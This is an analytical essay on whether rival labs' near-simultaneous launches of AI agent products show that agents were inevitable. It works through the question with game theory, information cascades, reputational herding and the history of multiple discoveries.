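# Whether the near-simultaneous launch of AI agents by rival labs shows that agents were inevitable

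## The agent launches and the argument drawn from them

In an agent product, an AI model plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account, instead of only answering questions. Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies released agent products. Most of these companies are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best level available. They compete for the same researchers and much of the same capital, though they make money in different ways.

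Some observers conclude from the timing that agents were inevitable, reasoning that so many rivals would not have launched them at once unless competition had left them no choice. Others attribute the launches to companies copying each other, shaping their plans to fit a story that investors liked, or adopting a technique that had only just started to work. The disagreement matters because if no lab could have held back, there is little point in asking whether any of them should have.

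### What an agent product does

The programmer Simon Willison called the term "agent" notoriously vague in *Introducing Operator* (2025), which he wrote on the day OpenAI launched its browser agent Operator. He quoted the definition that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in the launch video: "You give them a task and they go off and do it."

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed something stricter, because they were compiling a catalogue and had to decide what went in. They set four conditions. The product must work with little supervision. It must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things on a computer, and it must cope with vague instructions across a range of related tasks. (A chatbot that searches the web and summarises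 what it finds would fail, since it changes nothing.)

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a small request. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. A program around the model, called the harness, gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools, permission rules and the name of the folder the user is working in, then sends it all to the model.

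The model replies with a request to run a command that prints the contents of README.md. Because the model can only produce text, the harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the history, and sends it all back to the model. The next reply may contain another command, and the process repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until a reply contains only a message that the diagram is in place. The user wanted the changed file, not this message. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks something, the loop starts again with the entire history attached.

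None of this is unusual, and OpenAI publishes Codex's harness. The hard part is building a model that still makes sensible choices at the fortieth step. Reasoning training helps with this. It is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final results, and labs have used it at scale since 2024. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a simple version. The model had to put its answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. It was rewarded for a correct answer and for the answer's format, but not for the steps in between.

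To train agents with this method, a lab replaces the maths problem with a task whose outcome a program can check, such as writing code that passes its tests, and lets the model use tools. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 first scaled the method, that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 (a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) made it public, and that later work extended it to agents that act over many steps. Operator also builds on this kind of training. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes its model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning that came from reinforcement learning.

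The products fall roughly into several families. Computer-use agents work the same screens that a person would. Operator, for example, took screenshots of web pages, clicked, typed and scrolled, and handed control back to the user for logins and payments. Coding agents, such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work on files through a terminal. Office-work agents handle documents and business records. In *OpenAI vs. Meta, Anthropic & Europe*, the trade outlet OMR named the popularity of one of these, Anthropic's Cowork, as a source of pressure on OpenAI.

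Always-on personal assistants, the newest family of agents, keep working after the user has left. The best known are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and xAI's Grok Bot. According to *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), a dot has its own Linux computer in the cloud and asks permission before it uses a new tool. *OpenAI Dot怎么用？* (毕, 2026) describes a trial by the blogger Peter Yang, who runs a one-person company. Yang told a dot to check the sponsorship accounts for anything odd. It found five problems, including a finished job that he had never invoiced and a $10,000 mismatch in the Google account.

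### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the case for inevitability runs like this:

1. Rivals with different aims released the same kind of product within months of one another.
2. Independent actors converge in that way only under a common pressure.
3. That pressure was competition.
4. So the labs could not have avoided agents.

Hardly anyone writes it out in full. It turns up compressed, as when the consultancy SmarterX, in SmarterX's *Why Every AI Lab Is Now Racing to Build Agents*, wrote that Claude Code had set off a chain reaction across every major lab. (That is evidence of how people read the launches. It isn't evidence of what caused them.)

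Other works take the business case for agents for granted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, writes in *Aren't AIs just tools?*: "it makes business sense. Their users want it. Their investors are excited about it." *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, says that "capably agentic AIs are profitable AIs." Neither work tries to prove the claim, nor needs to for its own purposes. But the institute's reasons don't always hold at the same time, since excited investors can fund a product for years before many users bring in revenue.

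The evidence supports the premise that the launches came close together. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Companies incorporated in the United States made 21 of the 30, and companies incorporated in China made five. But two features of the catalogue limit what it can prove. It covers only public products, so it doesn't show whether other labs shelved agents they had built or decided against building them. Nearly all of the 30 also run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so they don't represent 30 separate decisions about what sort of model to train.

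Calling the agents "the same kind of product" also leaves out some differences. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, observed that the technology or the goal is often the same but the approaches differ: Meta released Muse to its enormous consumer audience, while OpenAI started with expensive subscriptions that mostly developers buy.

Premise 2 is weaker, partly because the labs may not have acted independently. Willison noticed at once that Operator's interface looked very much like a demonstration of computer use that Anthropic had shown three months earlier, and Fried describes dots as an answer to Muse. Companies that watch each other this closely can converge without any outside force acting on them. The premise also attributes the convergence to pressure, but a shared opportunity would have the same effect.

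Even if the labs were under a common pressure, it need not have been competition. *LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected people to build agents regardless, "because ML researchers love making things". That motive would operate in every lab even if none had rivals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also presents the influence of competition on which agents companies train and deploy as an important question that economists have the tools to answer, whereas Premise 3 assumes the answer.

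### Five explanations for the same launches

The strongest version of the argument rests on competitive necessity, the claim that a lab without agent products would have lost customers, money or staff to rivals that had them. Frontier labs mostly did not stay out, so firms that launched agents late are more informative about this claim than firms that launched early. Money is the obvious evidence, but revenue figures need careful reading because AI companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. In a fast-growing business, that figure is well above what the company has actually taken in over the past twelve months.

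Herding is a different mechanism, in which a company copies others' choice and puts little weight on its own information. This can be rational, as in an information cascade, where each newcomer ignores its own evidence and follows the earlier movers. For example, a lab whose internal tests of agents look poor might see that three rivals have launched, infer that they saw promise in their own tests, and launch too. But the second and third rivals may have reasoned the same way, in which case the apparent agreement of four companies rests on one company's tests.

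Funders may also have set the direction. When funders share an investor narrative, a story about where profits will come from, they reward companies that fit it. If so, a lab could gain from launching an agent that hardly anyone used, as long as the launch helped it raise money. This explanation has some initial plausibility because enthusiasm for agents came before proof that they were useful. As late as February 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* warned that running swarms of agents was expensive and exhausting, and that the costs would exceed the value unless early adopters could show real usefulness.

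Roadmap imitation means copying a specific rival's product, design or plan. Unlike a herding company, which follows others into agents in general, an imitator builds its own version of Anthropic's demo, for example, or Meta's assistant. Imitation should therefore leave traces, such as similar screens, shared code or staff hired from the rival. A company can also imitate the model itself through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, since it needs an existing model to learn from, but that it can spread advanced abilities faster, even from closed models.

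Another possible explanation is technical: agents became workable for all the labs at about the same time, so they all released them. Reasoning training is the natural candidate for what made this possible. OpenAI had scaled it by late 2024, and two Chinese labs had published working recipes early in 2025, so every frontier lab could start training models for long tasks within a fairly short period. The labs need not have feared their rivals for this to happen. It is therefore hard to argue from dates alone, since a shared technique and a competitive race would both lead to launches close together.

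But "workable" is a matter of degree. When OpenAI released Operator, it listed creating slideshows and managing calendars among the tasks the agent struggled with. Somebody had to decide that this was good enough to release to paying users. The technique alone doesn't settle that decision, which rivalry, imitation and investors can all influence.

These explanations can combine, and probably do. A new technique might determine the earliest date at which a decent agent is possible, a competitor's launch might determine when a lab ships one, and investors might determine how much the lab can spend on it. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of companies that adopt agents, found a similar mixture. Practitioners cited better reasoning and tool use, falling costs, and encouragement from senior leadership. These companies are the labs' customers, so the finding doesn't transfer directly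 to the labs, but it does suggest that looking for a single cause is a mistake. It is more useful to ask, for each cause, whether the launches would still have happened without it, and how much later.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call agents inevitable may mean that a single firm had to follow its rivals. They may mean that the industry would have produced agents under present laws and market conditions, whatever any one firm chose. Or they may mean that agents would have arrived under any rules. People often treat evidence for the first and weakest claim as proof of the third and strongest.

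In an example with invented numbers, two labs both sell chatbots and earn 10 each. If both switch to agents, they earn 8 each, because agents cost more to build and police and the labs are still dividing the same customers. If only one switches, it earns 9, because it pays the full cost of persuading websites and businesses to let agents in. The other lab loses customers and earns 5.

Once either lab launches agents, launching becomes inevitable for the other, because it earns 8 by launching and 5 by staying with chatbots. But if both had stayed with chatbots, neither would have had a reason to switch, because each would earn 10 by staying and 9 by launching alone. An industry without agents would therefore have been stable with the same firms and rules. An executive in this market could honestly say that their firm had to launch agents, even though the industry could have remained without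 them.

If a lab that launches alone instead earns 12, and the other payoffs stay the same, each lab does better by launching, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch and earn 8, though each would earn 10 if both waited. Agents are then inevitable for the industry under present rules. But a charge of 4 on any lab that sells agents would make waiting the better choice, whatever the other lab did. Launching alone would bring 8, compared with 10 for waiting, and launching alongside the rival would bring 4, compared with 5 for waiting while the rival launches.

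A defense of the strongest claim would need a reason that lies in the technology, not the market. *Aren't AIs just tools?* comes close to giving one. It argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective, whether or not the engineers wanted that. Even if this is true, it is a fact about models, and a product takes more than a model. Codex could not have touched README.md until somebody wrote the harness and allowed it to run commands. Staufer and colleagues also distinguish the capability of frontier models from the software that turns them into agent products. A law could apply to that software.

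The research organisation RAND has modelled the economics of such a restriction by comparing a "Tool World", in which AI may only assist people, with an "Agent World" of systems that perform tasks on their own at least as well as humans do. RAND treats the two as boundary cases, and its model does not show that governments could enforce a restriction, particularly with leading developers in both the United States and China. But the launches can't show that enforcement would have failed, because they all took place in countries that let companies sell agents.

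## Theory and experiments on why rivals make the same choice

Suppose two labs each have a working agent and must decide whether to launch it or hold it back. A year later, both have launched. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain this in at least three ways. The explanations differ on whether the labs were glad that both launched, and on whether they could have agreed to hold back.

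### Three games with the same ending

The invented numbers below show what one lab gets in each situation. Its rival faces the same numbers.

| Game | Both hold back | Launches alone | Holds back alone | Both launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain good business | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the earlier example in which a lab that launched alone earned 12. Each lab earns more by launching, whatever its rival does, so both launch and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each.

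The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. As in the earlier example where a lone launcher earned 9, each lab does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If a lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its average payoff is 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from launching. Holding back is better when q is above one half. So two labs that would both prefer that neither launched agents may both launch because each thinks the other is slightly more likely to launch than not.

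In the third game, launching is again better whatever the rival does, but each lab gets 3 when both launch and only 2 when both hold back. The labs launch because agents are a good product to sell, and neither is trapped.

An agreement to hold back would work differently in each case. In the stag hunt, a believable promise is enough, because a lab that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab gains by cheating, so the agreement needs a penalty, such as the charge on agents described earlier. Where agents are simply good business, the labs have no reason to agree to hold back. A government might still want to restrict agents, since the table covers only the labs, but the labs would oppose it.

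A lab in a prisoner's dilemma and a lab with a good product would both launch regardless of what rivals do, so the launches don't show which situation a lab is in. Its reaction to a rule restricting launches by all labs might, because the first lab should welcome the rule and the second should resist it. An executive's statement that the firm faces a prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence, because a firm that wanted to launch anyway has an obvious reason to say so.

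Real labs may also have different payoffs from each other, in which case one willing lab can be enough to bring in a reluctant one. Suppose one lab has the good-business payoffs and its rival has the stag-hunt payoffs. The first launches whatever its rival does. The second expects this and launches too, because it then gets 2 instead of 1, though it would have preferred a market without agents. Only the second lab can truthfully say that competition left it no choice.

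Labs also face this choice repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab holds back as long as the other does, but launches in every later round if the other cheats. A lab that cheats gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If each round matters w times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to w + w² + w³ + …, which equals w/(1 − w). That is at least 1 when w is one half or more, so labs that care enough about the future can hold back without outside enforcement.

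*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Pedro Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether students cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when they might play the same partner again. They cooperated about 9% of the time when they played only once with each partner. This rose to about 38% when every round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another with the same partner, so most choices were still uncooperative.

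Talking helps more in a stag hunt. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong and colleagues gave players a safe choice that paid 800 points whatever the partner did, and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, no pair in the later rounds both chose the risky option. When both players could first announce their intended choice, about nine pairs in ten did, though the announcements weren't binding.

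Students playing for small sums can't show how an AI lab would weigh a market worth billions. A product launch also isn't much like a round of an experiment, since a lab that falls behind may never get another chance on equal terms, and competition law limits what rivals may agree on. But the experiments show that people facing the same payoffs behave very differently depending on whether they can talk or expect to meet again. So the fact that both labs launched agents doesn't imply that both would have done so under other arrangements.

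Some models of AI races also let each team choose how careful to be, a choice the table leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams of varying skill competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety, at the risk that its AI causes a disaster. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, or when they know more about each other's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows that too much caution could lose it the race. On this model, competition may affect how much testing an agent gets before launch even where it doesn't affect whether the lab launches.

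Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that two states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because winning the race would be so dangerous. Each state would therefore have reason to cooperate if it were confident that the other was cooperating too. That argument depends on the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. A lab deciding whether to sell an agent that books restaurant tables faces no such danger from its own success, so selling it could easily be good business.

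A further complication is that a lab can hold back a product and still use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, where only the company that developed an AI system has access to it. They argue that the most valuable use is automating the work of the company's own AI researchers, which would help the leading company extend its lead. They expect that companies may increasingly cut back on public releases to gain a competitive advantage.

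Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping an agent secret is worth an extra 2 to a lab because rivals can't study it. Both labs holding back now brings 5 each, and a lab that holds back alone gets 3. Launching still brings 4 alone and 2 together. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does, yet the labs may be racing harder than before. An agreement on public launches alone wouldn't cover this competition. A lab that hasn't launched a product may therefore still be competing, and keeping an agent secret can be more competitive than launching it.

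### How competition can make a technology hard to refuse

The games assume that someone at each lab works out the payoffs. Competition can also spread a technology with less calculation, if groups that use it grow and groups that refuse it shrink. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this idea in academic work on technological determinism, the family of views on which technology drives social change more than people's choices do. Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated it in a 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours.

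In this mechanism, groups are at first free to ignore a technology. When one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others eventually come under pressure and must adopt it too or lose resources to those that have. Dafoe says that technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

Farming illustrates how a technology can spread even when it is bad for many of the people using it. Dafoe notes that the median person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time after the agricultural revolution. That makes the spread of farming hard to explain by what people wanted alone. It is less puzzling if farming societies could feed more people and push out their neighbours.

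The account works only when the technology gives a real advantage in a contest that matters, and when the groups that have it can take something from those that don't. The scale of analysis also matters. Historians who study the development of a single machine tend to find dead ends, competing visions and people making decisions. The early bicycle, for example, had no settled design. Dafoe accepts that such studies can answer the questions these historians ask, but thinks their methods are badly suited to explaining long trends, such as why societies become more complex or why it's hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power.

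Competition may therefore explain a broad, slow outcome for agents much better than a particular launch. It could support a prediction that, once software can usefully act for people, some companies will sell it and companies without it will struggle. It does little to explain why OpenAI released a browser agent in January 2025 instead of a year later, or why it gave the agent a browser.

Selection also takes time. A company that refuses to offer agents has to lose customers, staff or funding before others can learn from its example. When labs launch within months of each other, there is hardly time for this, so they must be acting mostly on an expectation that holding back would hurt them. That expectation may be right, but several labs acting on it doesn't confirm it.

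In the same interview, Dafoe also said that in crises a great deal depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring, and he gave this as a reason for joining DeepMind. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether critics of determinism were reacting to people who excused harmful technologies by saying that competition left them no choice. Dafoe agreed that critics make this argument, including about AI, but replied that people who want to change the course of a technology need to know where the system will resist them, or they'll waste their effort.

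### How a cascade forms

Expectations can spread through an industry even when much of the private evidence points the other way. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) and Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) independently showed how a whole group can make the same mistake without anyone being foolish or enjoying conformity.

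The model from Bikhchandani and colleagues is easy to restate for labs. Agents are either worth launching or not, with equal probability. Labs A, B, C and so on decide in turn. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each sees what earlier labs did but not their test results. What a lab earns depends only on whether agents are worth launching. (This removes the rivalry that drove the three games, so whatever copying remains comes from information alone.)

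Lab A has only its test to go on, so it launches if the result is good. If A launches, Lab B can infer that A had a good result. If B's result is also good, B launches. If B's result is bad, the two results cancel out, leaving the odds at 50:50, and B tosses a coin.

Now suppose A and B have both launched, and Lab C's test comes out badly. C knows that A's result was good. B's result was probably good too, but B may have had a bad one and launched on the toss. C has to compare how likely all this is in each possible world:

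- If agents are worth launching, A gets a good result with probability 0.7. B launches with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. C gets a bad result with probability 0.3. Multiplied together, these give 0.1785.
- If agents aren't worth launching, the same three events have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and 0.7. Multiplied together, these give 0.1365.

The chance that agents are worth launching is therefore 0.1785/(0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, so C launches despite the bad result of its own test. C would also have launched after a good result, so Lab D learns nothing from C's launch. This leaves D in the same position that C was in, and the cascade continues as D and every lab after it launch too. If A and B had both held back, the same reasoning would have led every later lab to hold back.

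To find how often cascades go wrong, suppose that agents are worth launching. A and B both launch with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, which starts a correct cascade. They both hold back with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, which starts a wrong one. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they make opposite choices, so their results cancel out and C is in the same position A was in. Cascades therefore settle on the wrong choice in 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595) of cases, or about 25%. The model is symmetrical, so if agents aren't worth launching, about a quarter of cascades lead every later lab to launch them anyway.

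A lab that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others helps, but only a little. If five labs shared their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 16% of the time. A cascade of fifty labs can still contain less information than those five results. Watching others helps even less when the tests are less reliable. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) reports that when signals are right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong in 43.4% of cases, hardly better than the 45% error rate for someone deciding alone.

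Banerjee explains the waste with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. People start out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's information cancels out the first's, which leaves the 51% in favour of A, so the second diner also goes to A. Everybody else follows, even though their own information favours B. If the second diner had gone to B, the third would have learned something from that choice, and the rest would have ended up at B. Each diner who follows is choosing sensibly, but the choice doesn't reveal their private information to the people behind them.

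Some labs have a stronger reputation for good judgment than others, and this can make a cascade start sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed player moves first, everyone else may follow immediately. A single launch by a lab that others regarded as the leader could therefore be enough to start a cascade. But if the first player's information is even slightly worse than the second player's, the second relies on its own, and later players have more to learn from.

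But cascades are fragile. Lab C was only 57% confident, and Lab Z is no more confident than C, because none of the launches in between added any information. Even public news slightly less informative than one lab's private test can make the next lab consult its own result again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where farmers adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Adoption rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers thought the corn tasted worse.

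Regular public news also makes a group more likely to reach the right answer. When private signals are right 75% of the time and no public news arrives, the cascade is correct 81% of the time. With an average of ten public signals per thousand decisions, that rises to 98% by the thousandth decision. If agents sold badly and everyone could see it, a herd based only on information should eventually break up. By late 2026, labs had nearly two years of experience with customers to learn from. A cascade therefore more plausibly explains the early launches than the later ones, unless something else stopped labs from acting on what they had learned.

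Several of the model's assumptions fit labs poorly. Labs read the same research and hire from each other, so their tests may share the same errors, and five results that look independent may provide only as much evidence as two or three that are. A lab also spends months building an agent before launching it, so the order of launches may differ from the order of decisions. A product that appears in March may result from a decision made before a rival's launch in January.

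Rivals can also make the same choice simply because they respond separately to the same event. If interest rates rise suddenly, many investors will sell shares without looking at what others are doing. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". The common technical cause described earlier has the same form, with labs responding to reasoning training instead of interest rates. In intentional herding, a person would have chosen differently without seeing others' choices. The two kinds of herding can look identical from outside. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest accounting for public information first and checking whether any similarity remains, but they warn that the possible causes of that remaining similarity are hard to separate without data on what people expected. For labs, the useful data would be what each one thought about agents just before and just after a rival's launch.

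### Whether people really follow the herd

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the cascade model into a game for students. The experimenters threw a die to choose between two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. Each student privately drew a ball, put it back, and guessed aloud which urn was in use, earning $2 for a correct guess. The drawn ball pointed to the right urn two times in three.

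In 56 rounds, the early guesses favored one answer strongly enough that a later player should have ignored a draw that pointed to the other. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds. Players earned nothing for agreeing with each other, and they all knew how reliable the draws were. The experiment therefore shows that people can make the same choice purely because of what they infer from earlier choices.

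Later evidence makes this look less automatic. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 experiments of this kind and used participants' actual behavior to calculate which choice would have paid best in each situation. Participants gave their own information far too much weight. When the best choice was to go against it and follow the others, they earned only 53% of what they could have, barely more than they would have by choosing at random.

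That makes it harder to explain the agent launches by information cascades alone. If engineers at a lab trust their own tests as stubbornly as these participants trusted their draws, a poor internal result should often have led the lab to hold back. Holding back would also have given later labs fresh information, just as a participant who stubbornly follows their own draw loses money but helps the others learn.

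*Information Cascades* (2007), by Jonathan Alevy, Michael Haigh and John List, compared more than 1,500 decisions made by students and by traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders were better at judging how much the earlier choices revealed, and they fell into fewer cascades on the wrong answer. They behaved the same whether the game involved winning money or avoiding losses.

Traders are a somewhat better comparison for lab executives because they make decisions under uncertainty for a living. But the experiment asked them about urns, with evidence of fixed accuracy, a set order of play and no loss to one player when another succeeded. A lab can delay its decision, run more tests, hire someone from a rival or launch a limited preview. It also decides through committees, whose members may have reasons to hide what they think. The experiments support the idea that capable people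 can fall into a cascade, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that OpenAI or Meta did.

### Copying to protect a reputation or to keep level

Executives may follow rivals even when they trust their own information, because they worry about how it would look to be wrong alone. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who care about their standing in the job market can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. Copying that helps a manager's career may be bad for the company and for society.

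In their model, managers are either smart or dumb and don't know which they are. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarises the crucial assumption that smart managers see "a piece of the same truth", while dumb ones see unrelated noise. Smart managers therefore tend to agree, even when an unpredictable event makes them all wrong. A manager who disagrees with a colleague looks more likely to be dumb.

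An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are smart. Smart managers all get the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, and dumb managers guess at random. An investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. Two managers each give an opinion, and observers later compare these with the result. Observers should put the chance that the second manager is smart at 64% if both managers were right and 53% if both were wrong. They should put it at 47% if only the second manager was right and 20% if only the second was wrong.

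So it's better for this manager's reputation to be wrong in company than right alone. Now suppose the first manager has recommended investing and the second has a signal against it. The conflicting signals leave the odds of success at 50:50. Speaking honestly gives the second manager an average reputation of about 33%, while agreeing gives about 58%. The manager agrees. (Observers who realise that everyone agrees for this reason will stop giving credit for it, but a dissenter can still expect to be marked down.)

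Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that reputational herding usually arises even if managers' signals are independent. Suppose people already lean slightly towards thinking an investment is good, and then a first manager invests. Everyone now leans further that way. A smart manager is more likely than a dumb one to get a correct signal, and the investment is probably good, so a manager who admits to a bad signal seems more likely to be dumb. Herding required correlated signals in Scharfstein and Stein's model only because they had assumed a special starting point at which a manager's signal reveals nothing about the manager's ability. If enough managers decide in turn, reputational herding eventually occurs whatever the starting beliefs.

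This matters for agents because there was already general enthusiasm for them. An executive who launched an agent that failed could point to the other labs that had done the same. One who wrongly refused to build agents would have had to explain that decision alone to a board, recruits and perhaps funders. The model can also apply inside a lab, where a researcher may keep quiet about poor test results after senior colleagues have backed the project. Unlike an information cascade, this sort of herd needn't break up as private doubts accumulate, because the doubters are choosing not to act on them.

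A firm might also copy a rival without thinking that the rival knows more or worrying about anyone's reputation. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sort theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others they believe are better informed. In rivalry-based theories, they imitate to keep level with competitors or to limit rivalry.

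Keeping level with rivals can make sense even when a lab expects the product to fail. Suppose its tests suggest only a 30% chance that agents will catch on. Building one costs 2, and the lab would lose 10 if agents caught on and it didn't have one. Staying out has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the lab spends 2 and launches. It has used its own tests to decide that launching is worthwhile as insurance, whereas in a cascade it would have ignored them. But if rivals mistake the launch for a sign of confidence, it could set off a cascade among them.

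Launching early as insurance makes sense only if catching up later is difficult. If a lab could wait a year, see whether agents had caught on and then build a good one for the same price, it would do better to wait. Claims that labs had to match each other quickly therefore depend on how much a late start would hurt a lab, which varies with the product and the customers.

Which company a lab imitates should also depend on why it is imitating. A lab looking for information should copy whichever company seems to understand agents best, even if they share no customers. A lab trying to keep level with its rivals should respond to whichever company could take its customers, even if that company seems badly informed. If such a lab sells mainly to programmers, it should have a strong reason to answer a rival's coding agent and much less reason to answer a shopping assistant.

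## Simultaneous invention and what clustering can prove

Rivalry, herding and a good product can all lead labs to launch agents at about the same time, so the timing alone may prove very little. Similarly, scientists and inventors often arrive at the same idea within a few years of each other, and sociologists of science have argued for a century about whether this shows that the idea was inevitable.

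### The case from multiple discoveries

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn printed a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Dorothy Thomas had collected them, largely from histories of science. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611.

Ogburn explained simultaneous invention by arguing that inventions mostly combine things that already exist. Once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to put the two together. Nobody could build an aeroplane until there was a light, powerful engine. Need wasn't enough by itself. People urgently wanted to stop babies dying long before they had the medicine to do it.

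This argument supports the view that agents had a common technical cause, with reasoning training in the role of the light engine. It gives much weaker support to the view that competition made agents necessary, since an inventor without rivals would have the same parts to work with.

A long list of inventions made only once wouldn't refute Ogburn, because people who already know of an invention have no reason to invent it again. But Ogburn was unsure how far the argument went. People seem to have invented the wheel in only one place, and he couldn't say which conditions had made it inevitable there and nowhere else.

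The list is also looser than the word "simultaneous" suggests. Saccheri and Lobachevsky share an entry on geometry, though they worked in 1733 and 1840. Kant and Laplace share the nebular hypothesis about the origin of the solar system, though Laplace's account was more detailed. Ogburn also thought that societies borrow far more than they invent, because borrowing is easier. Leibniz's calculus counts as evidence only because it didn't come from Newton, but labs that launched agents later could see what earlier ones had done and borrow from it.

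The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton's work, quotes a 1961 paper in which he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person), including those that look like the work of one person. For example, many of the scientist Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after he died, and others made them again.

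On this view, a single discovery is usually a race that ended early, because one scientist published and the others stopped. An article in the London Review of Books explains that Merton found support for this in scientists' concern for priority. They would hardly worry about being first if they didn't expect somebody else to get there. (Labs that rush out a product show the same expectation, though an expectation can be wrong.)

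Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which remained poorly identified. Historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it and failed. If funders supported fewer teams, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

Similarly, in Merton's account of genius, a great scientist does the work of many less talented ones, so without that person, several others would eventually make the same discoveries. His view is therefore compatible with long delays. It also makes the number of well-funded labs, which depends on investors, part of the explanation for agents.

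### How chance produces multiples

Multiples can be numerous even when many possible discoveries are never made. Suppose scientists make 1,000 successful attempts, and each lands at random on one of 1,000 equally easy discoveries. The chance that every attempt misses a particular discovery is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

The attempts follow a Poisson distribution, so if the average is m, the chance that a discovery receives exactly k attempts is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For an average of 1, the table in *The Poisson Distribution*, a teaching page on statistics, gives a 36.8% chance of no attempts, 36.8% of one and 26.4% of more than one.

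So of the 1,000 possible discoveries, 368 have no discoverer, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more. A historian can see only the 632 that somebody made, and 42% of those are multiples. Yet each of the 1,000 had a better than one in three chance of never being made.

The psychologist Dean Simonton compared this model with the historical lists. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of published papers, reports a 1978 study in which the Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had, both in Merton's data and in Ogburn and Thomas's. Simonton concluded that many possible discoveries fail completely and that luck matters too much for either social determinism or the "great genius" theory to hold. A 1979 study of 579 multiples found the most support for chance, followed by the intellectual climate of the time.

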